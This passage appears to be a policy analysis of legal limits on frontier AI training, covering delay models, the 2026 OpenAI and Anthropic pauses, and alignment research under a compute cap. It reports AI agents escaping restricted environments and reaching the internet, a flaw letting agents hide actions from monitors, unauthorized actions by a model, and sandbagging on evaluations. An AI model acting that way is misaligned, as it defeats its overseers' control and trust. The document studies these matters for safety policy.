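In a 2026 analysis of this trade-off, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. As Carlsmith summarises it, Bostrom finds that even a perfectly run slowdown generally helps these people only if it is short. Once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, a further delay of a few years might be worthwhile, but a decade or more would not. Everyone alive today runs some risk of dying before superintelligence arrives, so delay helps them only while it reduces the risk of death from superintelligence quickly enough to make up for that.

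Carlsmith makes a similar comparison and reaches a more favourable view of delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a risk of 0.75%. He assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, or about 10% over a century, rounding up from Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about 6%. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, further delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

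Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree partly about the average yearly risk of death. Bostrom puts it at 2.5%, assuming that people have an average of 40 years left. Carlsmith suspects that this is too high, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from the current death rate. A likely reason is that the world's population is fairly young, so few people now alive will die in the next year or two, but all of them would die during a long enough delay. The current death rate therefore seems the better guide for a delay of a few years, and Bostrom's figure seems better for a delay of several decades.

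The rest of the disagreement is moral. Carlsmith calls it a glaring omission to ignore future generations when the entire human future is at risk. If future generations count for a lot, the 0.1% figure matters more than the 0.75%, and much slower safety progress is enough to justify waiting. He also doubts that Bostrom has described what living people want, because on Bostrom's assumptions most people ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they plainly aren't.

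A formula makes the comparison easier to follow. It simplifies both analyses and belongs to neither author. Let m be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if someone builds it after a delay of t years, and let b be the yearly background risk. The chance of surviving the delay and then getting a good outcome is

S = exp(−bt) × (1 − m).

A longer delay raises S as long as m falls by more than b(1 − m) a year. If m is 20%, it has to fall by more than 0.6 percentage points a year using Carlsmith's death rate, 2 points using Bostrom's, and 0.08 points using the figure for civilisation.

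Now suppose m starts at 50% and researchers halve it at regular intervals. The table shows the delay that maximizes S and how much a two-year limit changes S.

| Time researchers need to halve the risk | Best delay, b = 2.5% | Best delay, b = 0.75% | Two-year limit, b = 2.5% | Two-year limit, b = 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | +33 points | +36 points |
| 10 years | 9.2 years | 24 years | +4 points | +6 points |
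| 50 years | No delay | 26 years | −1 point | +1 point |

The value of a legal limit depends far more on the speed of research than on which of the two death rates is used. A two-year limit is extremely valuable if researchers halve the risk every year, but has almost no value if halving it takes them fifty years. Speed matters in the same way in the small model of research and time, where 1,000 researchers facing a problem of 10,000 researcher-years halve the chance of failure about every seven years, and 2,000 would halve it about every three and a half. Anyone who wants a legal limit therefore has a strong reason to care how many people are doing alignment research and how well it is going.

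The table poses a problem for people who support a long pause because they think alignment is very hard. Slow research makes the best delay longer, up to a point, but it also reduces the benefit of each year of delay. Raising the initial risk, m, from 50% to 99% lengthens the best delay by only about the time it takes the risk to halve, which is roughly a year when research is fast. Bostrom's preference for short delays similarly holds even when the initial risk is 99%, because the best delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls.

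Real progress won't be this smooth. Carlsmith suggests the risk could drop by a percentage point or more a year at first, while researchers make the easiest gains, and then keep falling by more than 0.1 points a year for a decent period. The background risk could change too. If AI makes it easier to engineer a pandemic, each later year of delay becomes more dangerous, so a government that is going to pause has a reason to do it earlier. Safer, less advanced AI tools could instead help reduce those dangers during the delay. The years just after superintelligence arrives might also be dangerous in other ways, in which case people give up less by waiting. Overall, Carlsmith guesses that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years.

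The formula also counts against very strict conditions for lifting a limit. If m has fallen to 1% and b is 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile only while researchers remove at least about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for a formal proof of safety, or for near-universal agreement, without asking how much another year of waiting would achieve. The same criticism could apply to the Future of Life Institute's demand for broad scientific consensus on superintelligence, depending on how broad the consensus has to be.

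### Why Amodei thinks the time is now useful

Amodei changed his view between 2023 and 2026 largely because of what researchers could do with a delay. He writes that the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. He compares slowing down to study the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

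He finds current models completely different, "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the table's terms, he thinks the time needed to halve the risk was hopelessly long in 2023 and is now quite short.

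That may be right, but he doesn't quantify it, and having many failures to study doesn't mean researchers will know how to fix them. Some researchers would also dispute that weaker models taught them so little. His 2023 objection applies mainly to alignment experiments. Carlsmith lists other things people could do during a delay, such as preparing institutions for advanced AI or strengthening the rules that restrain it, and they could have started on those in 2023 without a better model than GPT-4.

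In Amodei's view, the best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. That leaves a rather short period for a limit, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that it has already begun and may end soon. Legislatures are slow, so one that waited for clear evidence that a pause would be useful could easily miss that period. This is a practical reason to create the legal power early, even if nobody uses it at once.

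In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By pacing, he means that training and technical progress continue while companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He does want legislation that could block the training of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, so he opposes a general stop but not every legal limit on training.

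Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out in time if it couldn't. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. The answer matters because the worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out. If Amodei would reject even a pause that included them, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that it can be developed safely, which supporters of a pause doubt.

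### What companies did with their own pauses

The last premise is a prediction that people will spend the time on safety. The closest evidence is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own training.

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, Fortune (2026) reported. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it was using smaller runs in the meantime to study how the models behaved and to check its safeguards.

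OpenAI spent the two weeks isolating its training systems more tightly, restricting their network access and monitoring more of what its models did. It also strengthened alignment training, and it restarted the large run on August 28. The new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough.

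A second pause followed within a month. cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, a Swiss news report, says that a model that should have had no internet access got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of only its most capable models for eleven days, from about September 20 to October 1. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting weaknesses that included previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and now trains its top models in an "offline world" of stored web pages.

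Outsiders could check a little of this. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and after OpenAI disclosed it, the Brotli project released updated versions and a public record of the problem. There was no similar confirmation of OpenAI's internal repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

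According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic claimed in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, a process that began in April according to Fortune (2026). It had also given pretraining researchers security and safeguards work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This was a small-scale conditional limit, with Anthropic acting as its own regulator.

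Anthropic's later delay was longer and was not prompted by an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and said he would extend it if necessary. The delay applied to pretraining, so Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models. It separately held back the general release of some new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and it adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research.

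Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest list of what Anthropic did with the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It was also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor.

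Here too, outsiders can check very little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the October prospectus for its stock-market listing, about a delay of more than a month to protect the weights against theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company moved something. That doesn't show whether the models are any better aligned as a result, and the work was still going on when Amodei announced the delay.

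### Why voluntary pauses are weak evidence

These episodes give the fourth premise some support. Both companies quickly moved skilled people from building products and models to protecting them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

But most of the work they described in detail was on security. Isolating a model makes it less likely to escape, and protecting its weights makes it less likely that a thief will run it without safeguards. Both are worth doing, but neither makes the model more likely to pursue what its developers intend. The companies also mention alignment training and better data, but a count of 18,000 repairs is weak evidence of how much alignment improved. A few weeks suits security work much better than alignment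 research, because engineers can close a known security hole in a week, while nobody knows how long it takes to learn whether a model behaves well only under observation.

A company that pauses by choice also tends to do so when it has urgent safety work waiting, and its staff do that work because it is the reason for the pause. A law would stop companies whether or not they had such work planned, including companies whose executives thought the law foolish. Companies stopped by law might use the spare engineers and chips to sell existing models, as in the version of Gan's pause that gives all the computing power to customers. Over several years, they might also dismiss pretraining researchers whom they would willingly lend to a security team for six weeks.

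Voluntary pauses also probably cost companies little, because executives can choose their length and exempt whatever earns money. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they can't have been very alarmed by it. A legal limit strong enough to matter would cost companies far more, so they would have a stronger reason to look for ways around it.

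A company that pauses alone has to hurry because its rivals keep going. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A law that stopped every rival at once would remove much of this pressure, and companies might then use the time more patiently than they did in 2026. If the law also let a company resume only after it had shown that its model was safe, good safety research would bring the next training run closer. A fixed pause would not create this incentive, because it ends on the same day whatever the researchers achieve.

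So companies could behave better or worse under a legal limit than in 2026, depending in large part on how the law is worded. A legislator who doubts that companies will use the time well could require them to devote a share of their computing power to safety research, or could fund independent researchers and give them access to the models. Either measure would make the fourth premise depend less on the companies' goodwill.

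### How fast research could use the time

The choice of research also affects how long a limit needs to last. The human enhancement that MIRI's leaders want would be slow if it depends on changing biological brains. Carlsmith considers another route, whole brain emulation, in which scientists copy the working structure of a human brain into a computer. The copy could work much faster than a person and in large numbers. He cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. A large increase in effort, or help from advanced AI, could speed it up considerably, but it would still depend on slow biological experiments. He expects capable automated alignment researchers to arrive sooner, and he thinks they are the better bet because there is a good enough chance of making them safe.

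Two studies offer evidence on how much such systems could do. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) examined automated researchers working to mitigate ten alignment failures. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from unpublished research and had the people who had done that research judge the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both of the study's cases.

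Someone who has already identified a failure can usually build a test for it, and an AI system can then try many remedies and keep whichever does best. Open-ended questions have no such test, so the researcher has to judge which experiments are worth running and whether the results support the conclusion. Alignment research needs both kinds of work because some of the failures that worry people most are ones nobody has noticed yet, and a remedy that does well on a test may only train the model to pass it.

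Two cases are too few to show what AI agents can't do, and agents have been improving quickly. But if automated researchers are good at repairing known failures and poor at open-ended work, progress under a limit would probably be fast at first and then slow down. The first year might remove a good deal of risk, but later progress would depend on how quickly people could find new problems and judge proposed solutions. Expert judgement would then be scarce. A limit would give experts more time, but the field would still need to train more of them.

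## Whether alignment research needs more capable models

A cap on training gives alignment researchers more time, but it also limits what they can study. If they learn to make AI safe mainly by working on more and more capable models, a law that stops those models also stops much of the learning. This may be the most serious objection to the argument that a cap helps by giving researchers time, because even people who accept that AI is dangerous can raise it.

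In the small model of research and time, suppose that a quarter of useful alignment research needs models above the cap. The rate of research then falls by a quarter, and the law has to lengthen the available time by a third to keep the total amount of research the same. If nine-tenths of the research needs such models, the law has to lengthen the time tenfold, which no cap is likely to do. Nobody has measured that share, and much of the dispute is about how large it is.

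### Belrose's case against a pause

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common objections to a slowdown, the idea that fast progress is actually better for safety. The AI researcher Nora Belrose turned this idea into a full argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which she wrote for an online debate when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Her case about research has four premises:

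1. Researchers make a complex system safe by watching how it fails and correcting it, because almost nobody gets such a system right at the first attempt.
2. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.
3. Alignment and capability work are almost inseparable.
4. Alignment research went badly in the years before strong language models existed.

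She concluded that a pause would cause another winter for the field, in which progress would stall and plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

Belrose's main example of the overlap with capability work was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people grade the model's answers. RLHF made text predictors better behaved and much more useful. Belrose argued that if critics say such methods are really advances in capability, that proves her point, since a law could hardly stop capability work and let alignment work flourish.

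For the fourth premise, Belrose pointed to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose thought some of this theory had done harm by spreading misleading ideas about how AI would behave.

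Daniel Filan disputed her history, according to *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Filan said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which she had criticized, got some things right and even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Alexander thought that the book made some useful theoretical points but that most of its practical guesses now looked outdated. Alignment research also had far less money and far fewer people before 2020, so the progress since then can't all be due to stronger models.

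### What has changed since 2023

The second premise has weakened the most over time. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, setting aside jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into saying something harmful. It would be hard to say the same of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A pause that began in 2026 would leave researchers plenty to work on, because they would have models that misbehave in serious ways.

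But these newer failures also support her first premise. Researchers could not have learned much about swarms of agents from a model that could barely act as an agent. Amodei agrees with Belrose about a pause in 2023 for much the same reason, though he disagrees with her about slowing down now.

Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every weight in a model, while parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain. She expected training to remove a secret plan almost automatically. Later experiments partly support her. Anthropic's auditing contest suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning showed that training can hide a fault as well as remove it.

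### Replies to the objection

The claim that alignment and capability work are inseparable isn't enough to support Belrose's conclusion, because a cap on training compute stops only the largest runs. Developers first applied RLHF to models they already had, so researchers could discover a similar method under a cap, even if it counted as both alignment and capability work.

Theoretical alignment research needs no new models, and supporters of a limit say that hardly anyone has tried it. It has received a tiny fraction of the effort that has gone into building models, so the failure of a few small groups is only weak evidence of what a large, well-funded field might achieve. It is still some evidence, because even a well-funded theorist with nothing to test can be wrong for years without finding out.

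A stronger reply is that researchers have barely begun to understand the models they have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, point out that no one can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these have public weights. Existing models still fail for reasons nobody fully understands, which leaves alignment researchers with work to do even if, as critics of a pause sometimes say, studying these models is like studying propeller planes to make jet airliners safe.

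If research did stall for lack of better models, a government could lift the limit. This makes a pause less risky, provided that officials can recognise a stall and are willing to act on it. Alexander reports Matthew Barnett's warning that some moratoria have outlasted their original purpose, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. A law with an expiry date would reduce this danger, though it might end the pause before researchers had finished.

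The remaining reply is that methods developed on the newest model may not work on its successors, which are the models that could be catastrophic. If a method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation, the chance that it still works after four generations is 0.75^4, or about 32%. Someone who wants a durable solution might therefore prefer a few years of slow work on general methods to a series of quick repairs.

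Belrose's supporters can cite the same figure, because if methods often fail to carry over, researchers have to test them on each new generation of models. Researchers can do some of this testing without training anything above the cap. They can develop a method on a small existing model, predict how well it will work on a larger one and check the prediction. But they can't check what happens at a level of capability that no model has reached, such as the point where a model can reliably recognise when it is being tested.

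People who want both stronger models and more time sometimes prefer a slowdown to a pause. Developers might take five to ten years to make as much progress as they did in 2025. Researchers would keep getting somewhat better models, and governments would not have to pick the right moment to stop or restart. Defenders of a pause answer that the right speed is just as hard to pick, and that a stop is easier to enforce. Another option is to allow progress in steps, which would give researchers new models to study, and to halt after each step until they understood the strongest existing models.

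David Manheim argued for regulation in the 2023 debate. According to Alexander, Belrose convinced him that the two sides differ mostly in their predictions, not their values. If so, evidence about which alignment methods carry over from one generation of models to the next could change minds on both sides.

### What each kind of research needs

Alignment research is varied enough that a single cap would affect some of it severely and some of it not at all.

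| Kind of research | What it mainly needs | Effect of a cap on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | People and time | None |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and auditing | Weights of existing models, and some computing power | Little, if researchers keep access to the models |
| Training experiments on existing models | Weights, and small or medium training runs | Little under a high cap, but slower under a low one |
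| Studies of new behaviour in stronger models | New models above the cap | Stops them |
| Automated research | Capable existing models, and a lot of computing power to run them | Lets them continue, but without better-trained AI researchers |

The details of the law matter most for training experiments. The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval in advance. By the 6 × N × D rule, researchers could train an existing model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion fragments of text without approval, and on about 17 billion with it. Many experiments that adjust a model's behaviour would fit within these limits. A large programme of reinforcement learning might not, because the model has to make many attempts at each task.

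Another rule in the treaty could hurt alignment research, perhaps more than intended. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. A new alignment method would not be on the list, so researchers could test it freely only in smaller runs until officials added it.

A careless definition could do even more damage. If lawmakers banned training above the threshold in California's SB 53 and still counted later fine-tuning towards that threshold, even a tiny safety adjustment to a model already above it might be illegal. Scher and colleagues avoid this by giving existing models a separate allowance. OpenAI continued smaller runs in August 2026, which shows that the distinction can work in practice.

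For automated alignment research, when the cap takes effect may matter more than how high it is set. The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, so AI systems could work on alignment for as long as the treaty lasted. But if the cap took effect before those systems were good at open-ended research, as the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests it might, they would mostly fix known failures.

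Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on automated alignment research. They think early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need these systems to be aligned already, or would have to get honest work out of misaligned ones. They concede that the approach might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now.

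### When alignment research speeds up capability

The overlap between alignment and capability work is a problem for alignment researchers as well as for supporters of a pause. RLHF helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT, whose success drew customers and investment to the whole industry, so companies could afford larger training runs. Research that makes models better behaved may therefore also speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

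In the small model, such a method makes the problem easier but leaves less time to solve it. If it reduces the difficulty D by 10% and the time t before the dangerous system arrives by 20%, then rt/D falls by about 11%, and alignment is less likely to be solved in time. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody can say how many months RLHF gained or lost. The effect also varies widely by type of research. An audit that finds a hidden goal does little to make a model more capable, while a method that makes an agent follow instructions reliably through a long task is worth a great deal of money.

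A commercially useful alignment method can shorten the time available for alignment research, because companies can spend the revenue it brings in on larger training runs. If the law limits those runs, researchers can publish such methods with less fear of this effect. This gives them a reason to want a limit even if they have enough time for their current projects.

A cap on compute can't remove the side effect entirely, because some methods let developers get more from the same compute. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to the figure Carlsmith uses. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could train a model under the 10^24 FLOP cap that equals one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

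Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size, or a wholly different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, could undermine a treaty with little warning.

Others think a cap would slow much of this progress by itself, since researchers often need large runs to develop better algorithms or to benefit from them. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for an American and Chinese slowdown, one commenter says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If a cap removed 90% of the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of four. One commenter's figure is too weak a basis for a treaty, but it shows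 how much the case for restricting research depends on the share of progress that requires scale or compute, which people could investigate.

The draft treaty would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and ways to train models outside monitored sites. Some of this research would be illegal and some would continue under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the illegal research. They might also interview researchers in neighbouring fields, track where they work and place foreign auditors in some organisations.

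Most alignment research would remain legal, but work leading to a discovery like RLHF would probably be banned if officials could foresee its effect on capability. Researchers whose work is close to what is banned might give up promising projects to avoid trouble. This could prolong the treaty, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope the restrictions can be narrow.

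### The surgical pause

If researchers learn most from the strongest models, a government could let development continue until just before anyone could build a dangerous system, then pause it while researchers had the best possible models to study. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". It would last almost as long as the country's lead over its rivals. In his example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for just under two years. A leading company could also do this alone, though it could pause for longer if its competitors joined.

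Alexander also notes an obvious weakness in the plan, which is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead over rivals is. Supporters of a surgical pause want governments to be very cautious about both. Governments would have to stop well before AI seemed about to become dangerous and restart well before rivals seemed likely to catch up, which would reduce the pause's benefit.

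Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar plan through formal analysis. Under many of the assumptions he tries, people now alive do best if developers move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and then pause briefly before full deployment. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system, followed by diminishing returns, so a pause of weeks or months might achieve most of the benefit. He also warns, in the abstract of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

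Bostrom's pause comes later than Alexander's. In Bostrom's plan, the dangerous system already exists, and its developer has to contain it while studying it. Scher and colleagues would stop before that point, because once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires much more intrusive inspection. The attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside a developer's testing, makes their worry about such systems more plausible.

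A surgical pause makes most sense if models become very useful to researchers before they become very dangerous. In the online exchange *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, one participant suspects that the danger will come first. The other replies that models are improving at programming and mathematics faster than they are becoming misaligned or good at covert sabotage, so the danger would come first only if there were a sudden jump. The speed-up at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that in 2026 models became more useful and more dangerous at about the same time.

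The AI Futures Project's plan is a much longer version of the surgical pause. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would place almost all AI chips in data centres that both could inspect. They would set a shared ceiling on capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at systems about as able as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would work on alignment inside secure data centres while people and other AI systems monitored them. The plan allows about ten years for this alignment work, although in the published scenario it is finished by around 2040.

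Plan A thus accepts Belrose's premise that stronger models are useful and still gives researchers years to use them. One of its authors, replying to a critic in another discussion of *AI 2040*, agreed that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy could be very difficult, but hoped that many people would make progress on it during the long period when they had access to roughly human-level systems. However, Alexander lists several reasons to finish within a decade or two, even if the research could use more time: the treaty could collapse, a country could make progress with the estimated 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find, and better technology could eventually let small groups build dangerous systems.

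The easiest way to abuse a surgical pause is to keep postponing it. A company can always say that researchers will learn more from the next model, and it will usually be right, but it can keep saying so until the next model is dangerous. Lawmakers could guard against this by specifying in advance which capabilities would start the pause, and by giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from another training run.

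### Licensed research above a cap

Governments could also ban most large training runs and license a few for research. The body that administers the draft treaty could make exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its director thought safe, including runs above the cap of 10^24 FLOP, though the United States and China could each veto an exception. The treaty already describes a procedure for permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which governments could extend to licensed runs. Officials would see all the training code and data in advance, inspectors from both countries would approve the run in writing at the site, and the administering body could halt it if the model showed worrying behaviour.

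Belrose predicted that such approval would slow safety research substantially, as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research in the United States. If each approval took three months and a project needed four experiments in a row, the approvals alone would add a year. Officials could approve a series of experiments at once, but they would then have less control over what researchers did after a surprising result.

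Licences also give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. A company could describe almost any reinforcement learning on programming tasks as a study of how models learn to cheat. Even if the company was sincere, the run would leave it with a more capable model that it would badly want to use. Officials would often misjudge a company's motives, so a good licence would focus on what happens to the finished model. It could forbid the company to sell the model or use it in capability research, and it could give custody of the weights to someone else.

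Openness would make relabelling harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that this would include training methods and alignment techniques, and that publishing them would speed up safety research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

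But published training methods also help anyone who wants to build a powerful model in secret. Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to publish the most dangerous methods. Publishing methods is therefore safest when governments know where nearly all the chips are, and it could be reckless if a treaty left many of them uncounted. One compromise is to show the methods only to auditors and approved alignment researchers, though fewer people could then spot a misleading label.

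### Reserved computing power

A law could instead reserve some computing power for alignment research. This would matter most for automated research, which needs a great many chips to run existing models but no new model above the cap. A legal reserve would survive a change in a company's priorities, which a voluntary arrangement might not. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, whose goal was to automate alignment research.

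An exemption for alignment research would be easy to abuse if companies decided what qualified. RLHF would have qualified, and so would almost any work that makes a commercial assistant follow instructions better. Monitoring the chips would not solve this. Inspectors may be able to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, but an AI agent looking for a better alignment method uses chips in much the same way as one looking for a better training algorithm, so someone would have to read the research. Scher and colleagues propose placing auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones, and a similar arrangement could work here if the auditors could understand the research.

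Governments could avoid some of the problem by giving the reserved computing power to independent researchers, who have no product to improve. These researchers would need access to the best models, so companies would have to trust them with valuable secrets. Some might later take what they learned to a company. They might also be less skilled at first than the companies' own researchers.

Exemptions are hardest to abuse when the research doesn't produce a stronger model. Theory, audits and most interpretability research meet that condition, so lawmakers could exempt them without asking about anyone's motives. Automated research needs closer supervision because the same AI agents could also develop better training algorithms. Training a stronger model to study it is the riskiest case, but if Belrose is right, it is also the research alignment needs most.

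## How alignment research supplies the tests for a conditional limit

Officials have to be able to tell an acceptable training run from a dangerous one, whether they license a few research runs or apply a conditional limit to every large run. The drafters of a conditional limit have to decide where it starts to apply, what a developer must show, and how someone else can check. Lawyers can write the clauses, but people who study how models behave have to supply the numbers and tests.

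An example shows how much the quality of a test matters. Suppose developers apply to start 100 training runs, 10 of which would be dangerous, and officials refuse every run that fails a test.

| Test | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused | Share of approved runs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of dangerous runs, wrongly fails 20% of safe ones | 2 | 18 | 2.7% |
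| Catches 95% of dangerous runs, wrongly fails 5% of safe ones | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6% |

Deciding by coin toss which training runs to allow would let through fewer dangerous runs only because it would let through fewer runs overall. With a better test, officials refuse more of the dangerous runs and fewer of the safe ones. But a better test doesn't help if developers can and do ignore the result. Better tests and the power to refuse a run are therefore complements, whether or not the law also gives researchers more time.

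### Choosing a threshold

A compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the American state laws, becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. A threshold based on capability would fit the danger better. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such thresholds "tripwires". One example is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. (Holden Karnofsky wrote this for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

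Nobody can responsibly run that test as it stands. In 2024 developers mostly gave models much easier tasks. This was fine while the models failed, because a model that can't do the easy version probably can't do the hard one, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", which are about as hard as the dangerous act. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, and its result is wrong if the model does badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the areas where the company was still developing advanced tests.

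A capability test also comes too late to settle whether a run may begin. For that, officials need something they can forecast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a candidate on November 22, 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the fragment (or token) that actually comes next at position i, then its log-perplexity over n tokens is

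L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

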